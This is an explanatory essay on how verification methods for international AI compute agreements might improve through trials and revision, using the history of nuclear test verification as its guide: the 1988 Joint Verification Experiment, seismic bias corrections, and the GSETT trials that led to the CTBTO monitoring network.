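# How verification methods for AI agreements can be improved through trial and revision

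## What verification is and how its methods can be improved

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Governments have used it since the 1960s to check each other's promises about nuclear tests, missiles and other weapons, and researchers now want to extend it to agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technology, places the international proposals for AI at a conceptual or early negotiating stage, and most of the methods for checking them have had little or no use. Nuclear inspection methods have been corrected over decades of use, and the record of those corrections is probably the best guide to how untried AI methods might improve.

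UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, distinguishes verification from monitoring. Monitoring means collecting information, for example with cameras, satellites or visiting inspectors. Verification also includes judging whether a party has complied.

Suppose two farms draw water from the same river, and in a dry year their owners agree that neither will pump more than a fixed amount each month. Each owner reads their own meter and sends the other the figure. This is a declaration, a party's own statement of what it has or does. The owner whose pumping is being checked is the prover, and the neighbour who checks it is the verifier. Since the limit binds both farms, each owner plays both roles. On the first of the month, the neighbour may walk over and read the meter, which is a routine on-site inspection. They can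 also look from a hill on their own land to see whether the fields across the river are too green for the season. States do much the same with satellites and seismometers, which they call national technical means. If the neighbour hears an engine running at three in the morning, the agreement may let them demand entry within the hour. This is a challenge inspection, which one party demands at short notice because it suspects another of breaking the agreement.

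The neighbour can make two kinds of mistake. One is a missed detection, where a second pump sits behind the barn all summer and the neighbour never finds it. The other is a false alarm, where a burst pipe floods a field and the neighbour takes the water as proof of cheating.

Because a challenge inspection implies an accusation, treaties set voting rules for it. Under what UNIDIR calls a "red light" system, the inspection goes ahead unless a treaty body votes to stop it. Under a "green light" system, it needs a vote in favour. Negotiators have mostly avoided defining national technical means, such as satellites and listening posts, because states also use them for other intelligence work.

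### How good a method has to be

A verifier can usually reduce false alarms by accepting more missed violations, or the reverse. Suppose a verifier meters the electricity at a data centre and raises an alarm whenever consumption runs 5 percent above what the declared work should need. Raising the threshold to 20 percent would prevent most false alarms caused by hot weather or ageing equipment, but it would also let a cheat use more electricity for undeclared work without setting off the alarm.

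Sampling is much more likely to catch large violations than small ones. If a verifier checks each record with probability *p*, and *k* of the records are false, the chance of missing every false record is (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 1 percent, the verifier would miss a single false record 99 times in 100, but would miss all of 300 false records only about 5 times in 100. This calculation overstates the chance of detection because it assumes that a check never mistakes a false record for a true one.

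UNIDIR regards complete verifiability as unattainable and unnecessary. The handbook's test is whether the system has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to act. What counts as significant can change, so a method can become inadequate even if it still works as designed. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) observe that a tenth of 4,000 warheads matters far less than a tenth of 100, so verification may have to become more intrusive as arsenals shrink.

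### What an AI agreement would ask parties to prove

Developers train an AI model by running a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Training and inference both use compute, the computing work that AI chips do, which engineers usually count in operations.

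An agreement might cap the number of operations used to train any one model, or let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. It might also require a developer to test a model before wide release, for instance for how much it helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that much of the work of verification is the same whatever the rule. The verifier has to establish which models, data and code the prover actually used, and can then run the required tests on them.

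The inference-only rule illustrates the difficulty because most chips that run AI models can also train them, so counting the chips in a building does not show what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe one way around this. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large volumes of data about how to adjust the weights, whereas a model that answers questions needs to send out only text. A verifier could therefore let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely with each other but restrict the group's connection to the outside. The group could still serve users but would be nearly useless as part of a large training run.

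Verification can focus on chips even though training also takes data, algorithms, staff and electricity. Baker and colleagues compare these resources by how specific they are to large-scale AI and how much physical space they take up. Datasets and algorithms take up almost no space, while electricity requires large facilities but has many other uses. AI chips are specialised, and a leading model needs thousands of them for months, so a verifier can account for them while intruding less on unrelated activities. Scher and Thiergart add that few companies make such chips, so tracking them from the factory is more practical than searching for secret data centres.

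This choice has drawbacks. The number of operations is only a proxy for what a model can do, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) acknowledges in its *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report, which it also published. Better chips and algorithms make violations easier every year, so Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed threshold can work indefinitely. Controlling data centres also does little about AI that runs elsewhere. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices in sensitive fields such as weapons.

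### Declared and undeclared uses

The farmers' agreement fails if the meter reading is false, or if the reading is true but there is a second pump. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, makes the same distinction when it checks that a state's declarations are both correct and complete. Baker and colleagues adapted this distinction from the IAEA and built their framework on it.

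For AI, the verifier would have to show that declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules, and that no undeclared uses exist. Each half splits again:

- **1.A:** The prover really did the training or inference that it declared.
- **1.B:** The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
- **2.A:** Known data centres do no large amount of undeclared work.
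- **2.B:** Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could serve for a violation.

Some rules need only part of this. To enforce a ceiling on how much computing power a country owns, a verifier needs declarations of ownership and subgoal 2.B, but can ignore what the chips are doing. A rule that depends on every subgoal is only as secure as the least secure one, because a prover who wants to cheat will do it where detection is least likely. A prover could also spread small violations over several subgoals so that they add up. Improving one method may therefore not make the agreement any more secure.

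Researchers have begun to divide the work along these lines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips. The device is meant to contribute to subgoals 1.A and 2.A, and the paper does not cover hidden chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines one version of the hidden-chip problem, on the grounds that nobody had seriously investigated whether a verifier could detect underwater data centers.

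### Six layers, mostly untried

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. Each, if fully built, could in their view cover all four subgoals by itself:

1. Security features inside AI chips would make the chips keep trustworthy records of the work they run.
2. Network taps, devices that copy or fingerprint the data passing through a cable, would let the verifier compare traffic between chips with the declared work.
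3. Analog sensors would measure such things as power draw, while trusted computers did recomputation: running a sample of the declared work again to see whether it gives the recorded result.
4. Whistleblower programmes would give employees a protected channel, and perhaps a reward, for reporting violations.
5. Interviews would put questions to staff, who might give a violation away without meaning to.
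6. National intelligence agencies would look for violations through human sources, intercepted signals and computer intrusion, with or without the prover's help.

Combining verification methods helps because they fail in different ways. For example, a state that wanted to tamper with its chips would need engineers to do it, and any of them might reveal the tampering.

The layers that depend on people could start soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a small and loyal group. The technical layers are less ready. Baker and colleagues found that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested", and expect that a determined state could get around these layers until research has advanced considerably. Engineers have since built prototypes of some of the equipment, but in 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still reported that the mechanisms behind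 the international proposals did not exist at the quality governance requires.

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They think that even on pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years, given serious effort. Their scheme needs purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trust, so it too can't start until these are built. Scher and Thiergart suggest that until the technology is ready, giving inspectors more access can often replace it. Inspectors could begin visiting data centres and counting chips almost at once, provided the prover lets them in.

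All these judgements rest largely on analysis. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, imagined ways to defeat each method, and sketched a plausible defence against every attack they identified. The worry is the attacks that nobody identified, and hardware security has a poor record against those. They report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component, even though it held a high security certification.

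### Four ways a method gets better

Mayhew and colleagues call nuclear verification an "adaptive practice", and their history of it contains four ways to improve a method. The method can go through trials before an agreement exists, improve through practice while the agreement is in force, be repaired after a failure is discovered, or be replaced under a successor treaty. All four require a feedback signal about how the method performs, someone who reads that signal, and the authority to change the method.

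A trial is a planned use of a method to learn how well it works, without legal consequences for the party under inspection. Its main advantage is that the organisers can know the right answer. They can hide a violation themselves, or hire a red team (people whose job is to expose the system's weaknesses by defeating it), and then count how often the verifier misses it. The engineers and inspectors on the spot see the result and can usually change the design the following week, because no treaty text yet fixes it. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilots first, then having the best available red teams attack the system, and only then manufacturing, since the best attackers have little time to spare. Trials also show how much an inspection burdens the host. UNIDIR notes that trial inspections can calm companies' fears of intrusion and disruption. The process is weakest afterwards, when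 governments have to decide whether to adopt what the engineers learned.

Once an agreement is running, inspectors learn which forms are ambiguous, which areas they can't enter and which instruments raise false alarms. Arms control treaties have usually sent such problems to a standing commission of the parties, which can settle them if the treaty gives it the power and the parties want it to. The parties have not always wanted it to. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019 after its commission failed to resolve accusations of violation from both sides. Practice is also less likely to reveal missed detections. A prover will object to a false alarm, but nobody complains about a violation that went undetected, so a method can seem to work for years while a party cheats.

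Repair begins when such a miss is discovered, so it has the most convincing evidence there is, but only after the damage. In 1991 the world learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while IAEA inspectors concentrated on the material and facilities that Iraq had declared. In the AI framework's terms, the inspectors were checking declared uses and had few means of finding undeclared ones. Nobody could overlook the failure, and the agency's governing board had the authority to respond, yet it approved the new model agreement for wider access only in 1997.

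A successor treaty allows the largest changes, because negotiators can rewrite everything. The American and Soviet agreements of the 1970s relied on national technical means alone. The missile treaty of 1987 added on-site inspections, and according to UNIDIR its success gave negotiators a model for the strategic arms treaty of 1991. The 2010 treaty, New START, then simplified the inspections, mainly to save money. The signal for these changes is the whole record of the old treaty, read by the officials who ran it and the negotiators who consult them. Governments and their legislatures have the authority to make the changes. This route is slow, and there may be no successor. New START has expired, and as of April 2026 nothing had replaced it. Mayhew and colleagues fear that skill in negotiating verification will fade as a result.

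Nineteen years passed between the treaties of 1991 and 2010, which is far too long for a technology that changes as fast as AI. The alternative is to include the authority to revise in the agreement from the start. The United Nations Disarmament Commission endorsed a version of this in 1988, in principles that UNIDIR reprints. Under those principles, an agreement should contain procedures for reviewing whether its verification still works, with dates for the reviews where possible.

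## The joint nuclear test measurements of 1988

In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a nuclear device underground while scientists from the other country measured the explosion with their own instruments. The two governments called this the Joint Verification Experiment, and people who want joint trials of AI verification tend to cite it as their model. The experiment was meant to settle an argument about measurement that had gone on since 1976.

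The argument concerned the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974. The treaty limits underground nuclear tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. From 1976, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they were observing the limit, but the US Senate did not consent to ratification until September 1990.

According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the choice of a 150-kiloton limit had little to do with verification. The US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, then learned overnight that the Secretary of Defense would accept nothing below 150. Distant seismic stations could have monitored compliance with any of these limits.

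Under the treaty, each side would, on ratification, tell the other the true yields of two tests for each geologically distinct testing area, so that the other could calibrate its measurements. But President Carter preferred to pursue a ban on all tests, and senators later hesitated to ratify the treaty partly because they doubted the measurements. As a result, the data that would have improved the measurements did not arrive until June 1988.

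### One magnitude, two yields

An underground explosion sends out P waves, pressure waves that travel through the body of the Earth much as sound travels through air. A distant station converts their size into a magnitude:

*m* = log₁₀(*A*/*T*) + *C*

Here *A* is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, *T* is the length of one cycle of the wave, and *C* corrects for distance. Analysts average the magnitudes from many stations, then convert the average into a yield with a formula fitted to past explosions of known yield. The Americans fitted theirs to their own tests in Nevada and some French tests in the Sahara.

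Nevada is an unusual place to test nuclear weapons. As the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for the US Congress, explains, the rock deep beneath the Nevada site is hot and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of the seismic energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits the waves strongly, so an explosion there registers as larger on distant seismometers than an equal explosion in Nevada. American seismologists had seen this kind of error in 1965, when they applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska and got 300 kilotons.

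Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give published formulas for both sites, with the yield *Y* in kilotons:

- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*
- Semipalatinsk: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

Suppose the stations measure a magnitude of 6.1. The Nevada formula gives log₁₀ *Y* = (6.1 − 3.92)/0.81 = 2.69, or about 490 kilotons, more than three times the 150-kiloton limit. The Semipalatinsk formula gives log₁₀ *Y* = (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75 = 2.20, or about 158 kilotons, which is close enough to the limit for measurement error to explain the difference.

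The Semipalatinsk formula dates from 1992. Before that, American analysts had to take the Soviet magnitude, subtract a "bias correction" for the colder rock, and put the result into the Nevada formula. The size of the correction could decide whether a test looked legal. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, use a slightly different Nevada formula for large explosions, log₁₀ *Y* = 1.25*m* − 4.95. For the same magnitude of 6.1 it gives these yields:

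| Correction subtracted | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 473 kilotons |
| 0.20 (official US value from 1977) | 266 kilotons |
| 0.35 (used in calculations that the Office of Technology Assessment reprinted) | 173 kilotons |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh's preferred value) | 130 kilotons |

Raising the correction by 0.1 magnitude units lowers the yield estimate by about a quarter. At this magnitude, the later Semipalatinsk formula amounts to a correction of about 0.38, so the critics of the official value were much closer to correct.

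### The accusation of cheating

The US Air Force office that monitored Soviet tests began reporting yields well over the 150-kiloton limit as soon as it took effect in 1976. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the office's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction. But van der Vink and Paine report that the panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test, even if that meant more false alarms. From 1981 the US government publicly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, without explaining this tradeoff in its reports to Congress.

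Analysts could test the correction without knowing any Soviet yields. Explosions also produce Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada. Evernden and Marsh compared the two kinds of wave for 33 Soviet tests. With no correction, P waves gave yields three to four times as large as Rayleigh waves did. The two sets of estimates agreed when the correction was about 0.35 for the Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya and 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

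This didn't remove every doubt. Even with a correction of 0.45, the estimated yields of the five largest tests at Semipalatinsk averaged about 175 kilotons, which Evernden and Marsh attributed to rock properties or small errors in the formulas. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues calculated an average of about 150 kilotons for the six largest, in work reprinted by the Office of Technology Assessment. They used a smaller correction, but also adjusted for differences between stations and used Rayleigh waves where they could.

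Some readings above the limit were inevitable. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of its tests will measure higher. By some estimates, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests measured above the limit, as did about the same number of American tests when estimated by the same method.

The administration also stressed its claim that seismic estimates were uncertain by a factor of two. That uncertainty means that 95 of every 100 measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might actually be 300. Van der Vink and Paine answer that a 300-kiloton test has less than 1 chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. A country that cheats can't control whether random error makes its test look smaller or larger, and each further illegal test is another chance of being caught.

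Random error also shrinks when analysts combine independent methods. If each of *n* methods has an uncertainty factor *K*, the combined factor is *K*^(1/√*n*), so three methods with a factor of 2 give about 1.5. Averaging does not reduce an error that shifts every estimate in the same direction, as the wrong bias correction did. Only calibration against explosions of known yield could remove that error.

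By 1988 the government had raised its correction several times, but it did not withdraw the charge. In June of that year the director of the US arms control agency told a House committee that the evidence of likely violations had grown stronger. When members asked why, the director replied that the United States called violations likely because it could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. By that standard, no improvement in the bias correction could have cleared the Soviet Union, because the remaining uncertainty counted as evidence of violations.

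### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Private scientists installed instruments near the Soviet test site two years before their governments did. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the site. A team from three American universities opened the first on 9 July (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*). Thomas Cochran of the council told reporters that the project had strong Soviet support, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

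The Soviet Union had suspended nuclear testing until February 1987, so at first the stations had no nuclear explosions to record. They could still show how well the local rock carried seismic waves. This mattered because, according to an abstract in the grants database Grantome, the nearest earlier recordings came from Iran, Afghanistan and India, and the waves had crossed geologically active regions on the way. Leith (1987) described the geology of the three sites and found low heat flow at two of them, which is consistent with cold rock under Kazakhstan.

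In September 1987 the partners also recorded chemical explosions of known size. Khalturin and colleagues list two 9-ton charges, with magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, and one 20-ton charge, with a magnitude of only 2.7. The 20-ton charge blew out at the surface, so less of its energy went into the ground. Even a known yield is therefore a poor guide to magnitude unless the explosion is well buried. Charges this small also could not establish the correction for a 150-kiloton test, since the right value may change with yield.

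The stations did show that the Soviet government would allow American seismometers on its territory. Members of Congress proposed in July 1987 that the US Geological Survey install 12 more. The White House refused, while a Pentagon official complained to the Senate that seismologists had "no hard data" from the Soviet Union.

### A cable beside the bomb

The Reagan administration wanted a different method, called CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments). The verifier lowers an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the one that holds the nuclear device. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom upwards, and a recorder at the surface tracks how quickly it gets shorter. A larger explosion drives the shock wave outwards faster.

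The Office of Technology Assessment gives the formula that analysts fitted to these recordings. The radius of the shock wave in metres, *t* milliseconds after an explosion of *W* kilotons, is

*R* = 6.29 *W*^(1/3) (*t*/*W*^(1/3))^0.475

After one millisecond, the shock wave from a 150-kiloton explosion has a radius of 15.1 metres, compared with 15.9 metres for a 200-kiloton explosion. The verifier therefore has to know the distance between the cable and the bomb, hundreds of metres underground, to well within a metre. The formula's accuracy also depends on the rock. It works well in granite, but in one small test in loose sediment it gave only about 60 percent of the true yield.

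The administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for CORRTEX at Soviet sites, for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. That figure seems about right. *Yield Determination Uncertainties Using the Strong-Shock Algorithm* (Pound and Kent, 1990) analysed forty explosions and found an uncertainty of roughly 26 percent for yields above 40 kilotons. But the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that seismic methods would also reach a factor of 1.3 once the Soviet site was calibrated, and about 1.5 to 1.6 without calibration.

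### The two shots

Specialists from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats with the treaty. They proposed an experiment to try the rival methods side by side, according to Lab-to-Lab's *Joint Verification Experiment*, part of an online history of cooperation between the laboratories. The two governments agreed to design and conduct it at the Washington summit that December. A Soviet delegation visited the Nevada Test Site in January 1988, and the foreign ministers signed a detailed agreement in Moscow in May. American military transport aircraft flew to Semipalatinsk.

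Each country would explode one device at its own site, and both teams would measure each explosion. The verifiers had to get close to a nuclear device without learning how it worked. The cable method made this harder because the shape of the container and the equipment inside it can distort the shock wave. To get an accurate reading, a verifier needs to know something about the arrangement or have the host accept limits on it. The physicist Frederick Lamb called such methods more intrusive than seismic ones. Little about the safeguards is public, but a National Archives inventory lists an evaluation of an "Anti-Intrusion Device" and a memo on "JVE Intrusiveness Issues". The device presumably stopped the cable from carrying design information to the visitors' recorders along with the shock data.

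The Nevada explosion, code-named Kearsarge, took place on 17 August. According to newspaper reports recounted by van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX, the method the United States favoured, put the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation of the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, as planned. The State Department said the test had been within the limit.

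These numbers are too little evidence to conclude that seismic measurement was better, because they come from press reports of one explosion, and TASS had good reason to publicize the comparison. If the true yield was 140 kilotons, a reading of 163 was too high by a factor of 1.16, well within the error claimed for CORRTEX. But the administration had spent years treating seismic readings above 150 as signs of cheating, and CORRTEX, the method it preferred, had now produced a reading above 150 for a test it knew to be legal.

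The Soviet explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Seismologists later estimated its yield from P waves at about 112 kilotons. The US government would not publish the official figure, or the yields of five earlier Soviet tests that Moscow had handed over, although a Soviet minister said that Moscow had no objection. A former American negotiator maintained that the two sides had never agreed to publish the yields. Outside seismologists therefore couldn't use the best calibration data and had to rely on yields that Soviet scientists published in a journal in 1989. Ringdal (1989) compared Soviet yield figures with recordings made in Norway and concluded that one type of seismic wave could give very accurate yield estimates.

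The new protocol, which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in June 1990, kept both methods. For tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the verifier could lower its own cable beside the device and record the test at three seismic stations inside the host country. For tests above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to examine the rock at the site.

### Whether the experiment brought ratification

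Participants tend to credit the experiment with the treaty's ratification. Lab-to-Lab's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* explains that comparing the methods would allow agreement on a protocol, which would lead to ratification, and adds, "This is exactly what happened". The order of events is consistent with this account. Five days after the Soviet test, the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a formal assessment of how well the United States could monitor the treaty. In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped alleging "likely" violations and wrote only of what "past evidence suggested". The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September.

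Van der Vink and Paine argue instead that seismic monitoring was already good enough, and that the real dispute was over whether the United States should stop testing. CORRTEX needs an announced explosion and a hole drilled in advance, so it cannot detect secret tests and would not help verify a complete ban. They quote Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post at the Pentagon, as writing that officials hoping to slow a test ban regarded these limitations "as virtues". Both writers had been involved in the debate, since Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine worked for the organisation that set up the Kazakhstan stations. But Gaffney had served in the administration and had no obvious reason to help its critics.

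The critics' technical argument is strong, but it depends on calibration. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the original treaty gave neither side a way to check the other's reported yields. A government that understated the yields of its calibration tests would make all its later tests look smaller too. Someone had to measure at least one Soviet explosion independently, and the experiment did that. The Office also argued in the same report that after such a calibration there would be no need to keep using CORRTEX. The critics therefore had a much stronger argument against using CORRTEX routinely than against trying it once.

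The joint measurements could not have happened without the political thaw. In 1979 Moscow accepted an American proposal for a seismic station at Obninsk, but Washington withheld the equipment after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. By 1988 Gorbachev wanted agreements on missiles and conventional forces, and a Soviet official later told Paine that policy on testing had amounted to a wish "not to offend" the Americans. That helps explain why Moscow accepted a method it had little technical reason to prefer.

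The experiment probably explains why the treaty was ratified when it was. The administration had committed to on-site measurement, and the two test explosions and the protocol let it accept the treaty without admitting that its old seismic estimates had been wrong. It is much less likely that the treaty was unverifiable before the experiment.

The protocol's on-site methods were used only briefly. The last Soviet nuclear test took place on 24 October 1990, before the treaty entered into force that December, so American inspectors never used the cable to enforce the limit on a Soviet explosion. Seismic monitoring lasted longer. In April 1988, American universities and the Geological Survey had begun a programme with the Soviet Academy that planned about 20 stations across the Soviet Union, and seismometers later became central to the global network that monitors for tests of any size.

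## The monitoring network for the ban on all nuclear tests

Both sides had announced the explosions measured in 1988. A ban on all tests is harder to check because the verifier has to find an unannounced explosion anywhere on Earth and tell it apart from an earthquake or a quarry blast. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which imposes such a ban, opened for signature in September 1996. By then an experimental version of its seismic network had been running for twenty months, and seismologists had been trying out parts of the design since 1980.

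Their work began in July 1976, when the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Governments appointed the members, and more than 50 countries took part over the next twenty years. According to North and Stead's *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*, every report, procedure and data format needed unanimous agreement. The members disagreed about how their work related to a treaty, but they could still work on methods. In a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986), some delegations called the two "organically linked", while others considered treaty requirements outside the Group's responsibilities.

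The Group's 1978 design called for more than 50 seismic stations to record ground movements, the telecommunications network of the world's weather services to carry the readings, and international data centres to combine them. Waves from one explosion reach different stations at different times, so a centre has to find a set of arrival times that fits a single place and moment. Unrelated tremors can produce such a set by chance, and a small explosion may register at too few stations to produce one.

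### GSETT-1: exchanging measurements

The Group's first technical test, GSETT-1, ran from 15 October to 14 December 1984. Analysts at 75 stations in 37 countries measured the waves on their recordings and sent only the resulting numbers. Centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington each turned these into daily lists of seismic events.

About a quarter of the data never reached any centre, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986), the Group's full account of the test. On average, the centres received 89 percent of the data from northern-hemisphere stations but only 44 percent from southern ones, which were already scarce. From Wellington, New Zealand, they received two and a half days' worth of data out of 49. Engineers could fix some faults during the test, as when the Washington centre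 replaced a slow line in November. But to the Group's surprise, the overall share of data that arrived did not improve with practice, because the circuits to Africa and South America were too slow.

Message handling also went wrong. About 30 percent of the messages were duplicates, and one arrived 24 times. Stations gave each resent message a new number, so the centres struggled to work out which messages were still missing. Nearly half the messages contained irregularities, which staff spent hours correcting by hand.

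The three centres also disagreed about what had happened underground. In the 49 days of the main phase, Stockholm listed 761 events, Washington 757 and Moscow only 415. They had received different data and used different rules. Moscow's program needed readings from more stations before it reported an event. Reviewers there accepted 99 percent of the events on the program's preliminary lists, compared with 83 percent in Stockholm and 81 percent in Washington. Moscow therefore had fewer false alarms but probably missed more real events.

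For the last two weeks, the centres compared their lists before publishing them. Moscow's list then contained 69 percent of Stockholm's events, compared with 47 percent over the whole main phase. The Group recommended digital stations, a new numbering system and common rules for accepting events. It also wanted to test whether every centre would get the same results from the same data. Two weeks had been too short to establish communications, so it recommended allowing at least six weeks for this in the next test.

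### GSETT-2: four centres and their disagreements

The full-scale part of GSETT-2 lasted from 22 April to 9 June 1991, with 60 stations in 34 countries. This time most stations also sent segments of their recordings, so a centre could check a station's measurements and look for signals the station's analysts had missed. A centre in Canberra joined the three earlier ones, and fast links connected all four.

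According to the Group's report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), fewer than 2 percent of messages now had format errors. That figure may not cover all the irregularities counted in 1984, but it suggests that the procedures had improved a great deal. However, about 20 percent of the detections arrived late, and the centres received more than 3,000 duplicate messages. Final bulletins generally came out a day or two behind the seven-day schedule, and a few were at least fifteen days late.

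Even with better links, all four centres reported only about 40 percent of the events in the final bulletins. The locations were also doubtful. Large earthquakes mostly occur along the well-mapped boundaries between the Earth's plates, but the bulletins showed them scattered around those boundaries. About half the stations were in or near Europe, so the network detected many small European quarry blasts but covered Africa and South America thinly. The Group also acknowledged that it had not yet addressed how to identify the source of a seismic event, although governments would need to know this to judge compliance.

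North and Stead report that reconciling the four centres' results was so complex that the Group concluded one centre would be better. The test also showed that email worked better than telex. Around the same time, political changes at the end of the Cold War removed objections to sending continuous recordings as they were made. This allowed a much simpler design, in which stations sent their raw data to one place.

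### GSETT-3: five years of daily operation

A prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia, began receiving data in 1993, and the full-scale phase of GSETT-3 started on 1 January 1995. The centre collected continuous recordings from more than 50 stations and at first published a reviewed bulletin within 48 hours of the end of each day. The bulletins covered every day until February 2000 except 8–14 May 1995, when the centre's database failed. The database failed again for four days in March 1997, but the centre still produced a bulletin for each of those days.

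The trial was long enough for the staff to run smaller experiments within it. In May 1996 two teams analysed the same data independently, and their lists of events differed mainly near the system's detection limit. Another experiment that July used much more data from the auxiliary stations, which a centre consults only when it needs them, but this brought only minor improvements. A magnitude 8.2 earthquake near the Kuril Islands in October 1994 had already exposed a scaling problem in the software that grouped arrivals into events, and the centre introduced a new program in 1996.

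By 2000 the staff had set the software to be oversensitive so that it would miss fewer real events, accepting many false alarms because analysts could remove them. Analysts threw out about half the events the software proposed and added others it had missed, which made up about a tenth of the final bulletin. They then told the programmers what the software had got wrong.

Ringdal (1996), in *Monitoring a CTBT*, concluded from the first year that the centre needed duplicates of its key equipment to reach the required reliability of at least 99 percent, and that the evaluators should know the system well but not operate it. Ringdal was the Group's scientific secretary, and North and Stead worked at the prototype centre, so both accounts come from insiders. But earthquake agencies with no stake in the treaty also benefited. The US Geological Survey's catalogue included magnitudes for many more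 events after the Survey began using the centre's readings in 1995. The International Seismological Centre found fewer events that all other agencies had missed, especially in the southern oceans.

Progress was slower on the other methods planned for the treaty. Engineers added underwater sound and radioactivity data in 1996 and low-frequency sound in the air in 1998, but they had few signals from known sources to test the sound methods against. Governments signed the treaty while this part of the system was still experimental. The trial ended on 20 February 2000, when a permanent centre in Vienna took over.

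### The permanent network

The treaty provides for 337 facilities using four technologies:

- 170 seismic stations record waves in the ground.
- 11 hydroacoustic stations listen for explosions in the oceans.
- 60 infrasound stations detect low-frequency sound in the atmosphere.
- 80 radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles, and some also collect gases. Sixteen laboratories analyse samples from them.

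The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs the network from Vienna. Its data centre processes the recordings and can screen out events that look natural, but governments decide whether an event was a nuclear test. According to an anniversary book from the CTBTO, the network had 80 monitoring stations in 2005 and 300 facilities several years later.

The network's designers aimed to detect explosions equivalent to about one kiloton of TNT. According to CTBTO (2026), the network can now generally identify events consistent with a nuclear explosion from about half a kiloton upwards, though its sensitivity varies with the distance to stations and the background noise.

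North Korea's six nuclear explosions between 2006 and 2017 were the network's first tests against real, unannounced sites. *Unfinished Business*, UNIDIR's history of the treaty negotiations, treats the first explosion as a reason to bring the treaty into force. Twenty-two of the network's seismic stations detected that explosion, 61 detected the second in 2009, and 94 detected the third in 2013. More than 100 detected the last and largest. The increase is a poor measure of how much the network improved, because the explosions were also getting bigger.

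The first test had a magnitude of about 4.1 and the last about 6.1. Their yields would be roughly 0.3 and 160 kilotons under the Semipalatinsk formula, though the rock and the depth of the explosions may differ from those at Semipalatinsk. Published estimates for the last test range from about 100 to 250 kilotons. The network can therefore locate a large test far more confidently than anyone can estimate its yield.

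Seismometers also cannot show that an explosion was nuclear. The network therefore looks for radioactive gas, which may leak from the test site and drift to a station. A station in Canada detected such gas about two weeks after the 2006 test, and one in Japan did about 55 days after the 2013 test. The network found none after the 2009 test, even though that explosion was larger than the one in 2006. Whether gas escapes depends on how well the rock seals it in, so even a sensitive instrument may detect nothing.

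### Practising inspections

The treaty addresses this uncertainty through on-site inspections, in which a team would search up to 1,000 square kilometres for leaking gas, small aftershocks or disturbed ground. Ringdal had named the same figure as the target for seismic location, so that a bulletin could narrow the search to an area inspectors could cover. In 1996 the network still needed considerable calibration to meet this target on every continent.

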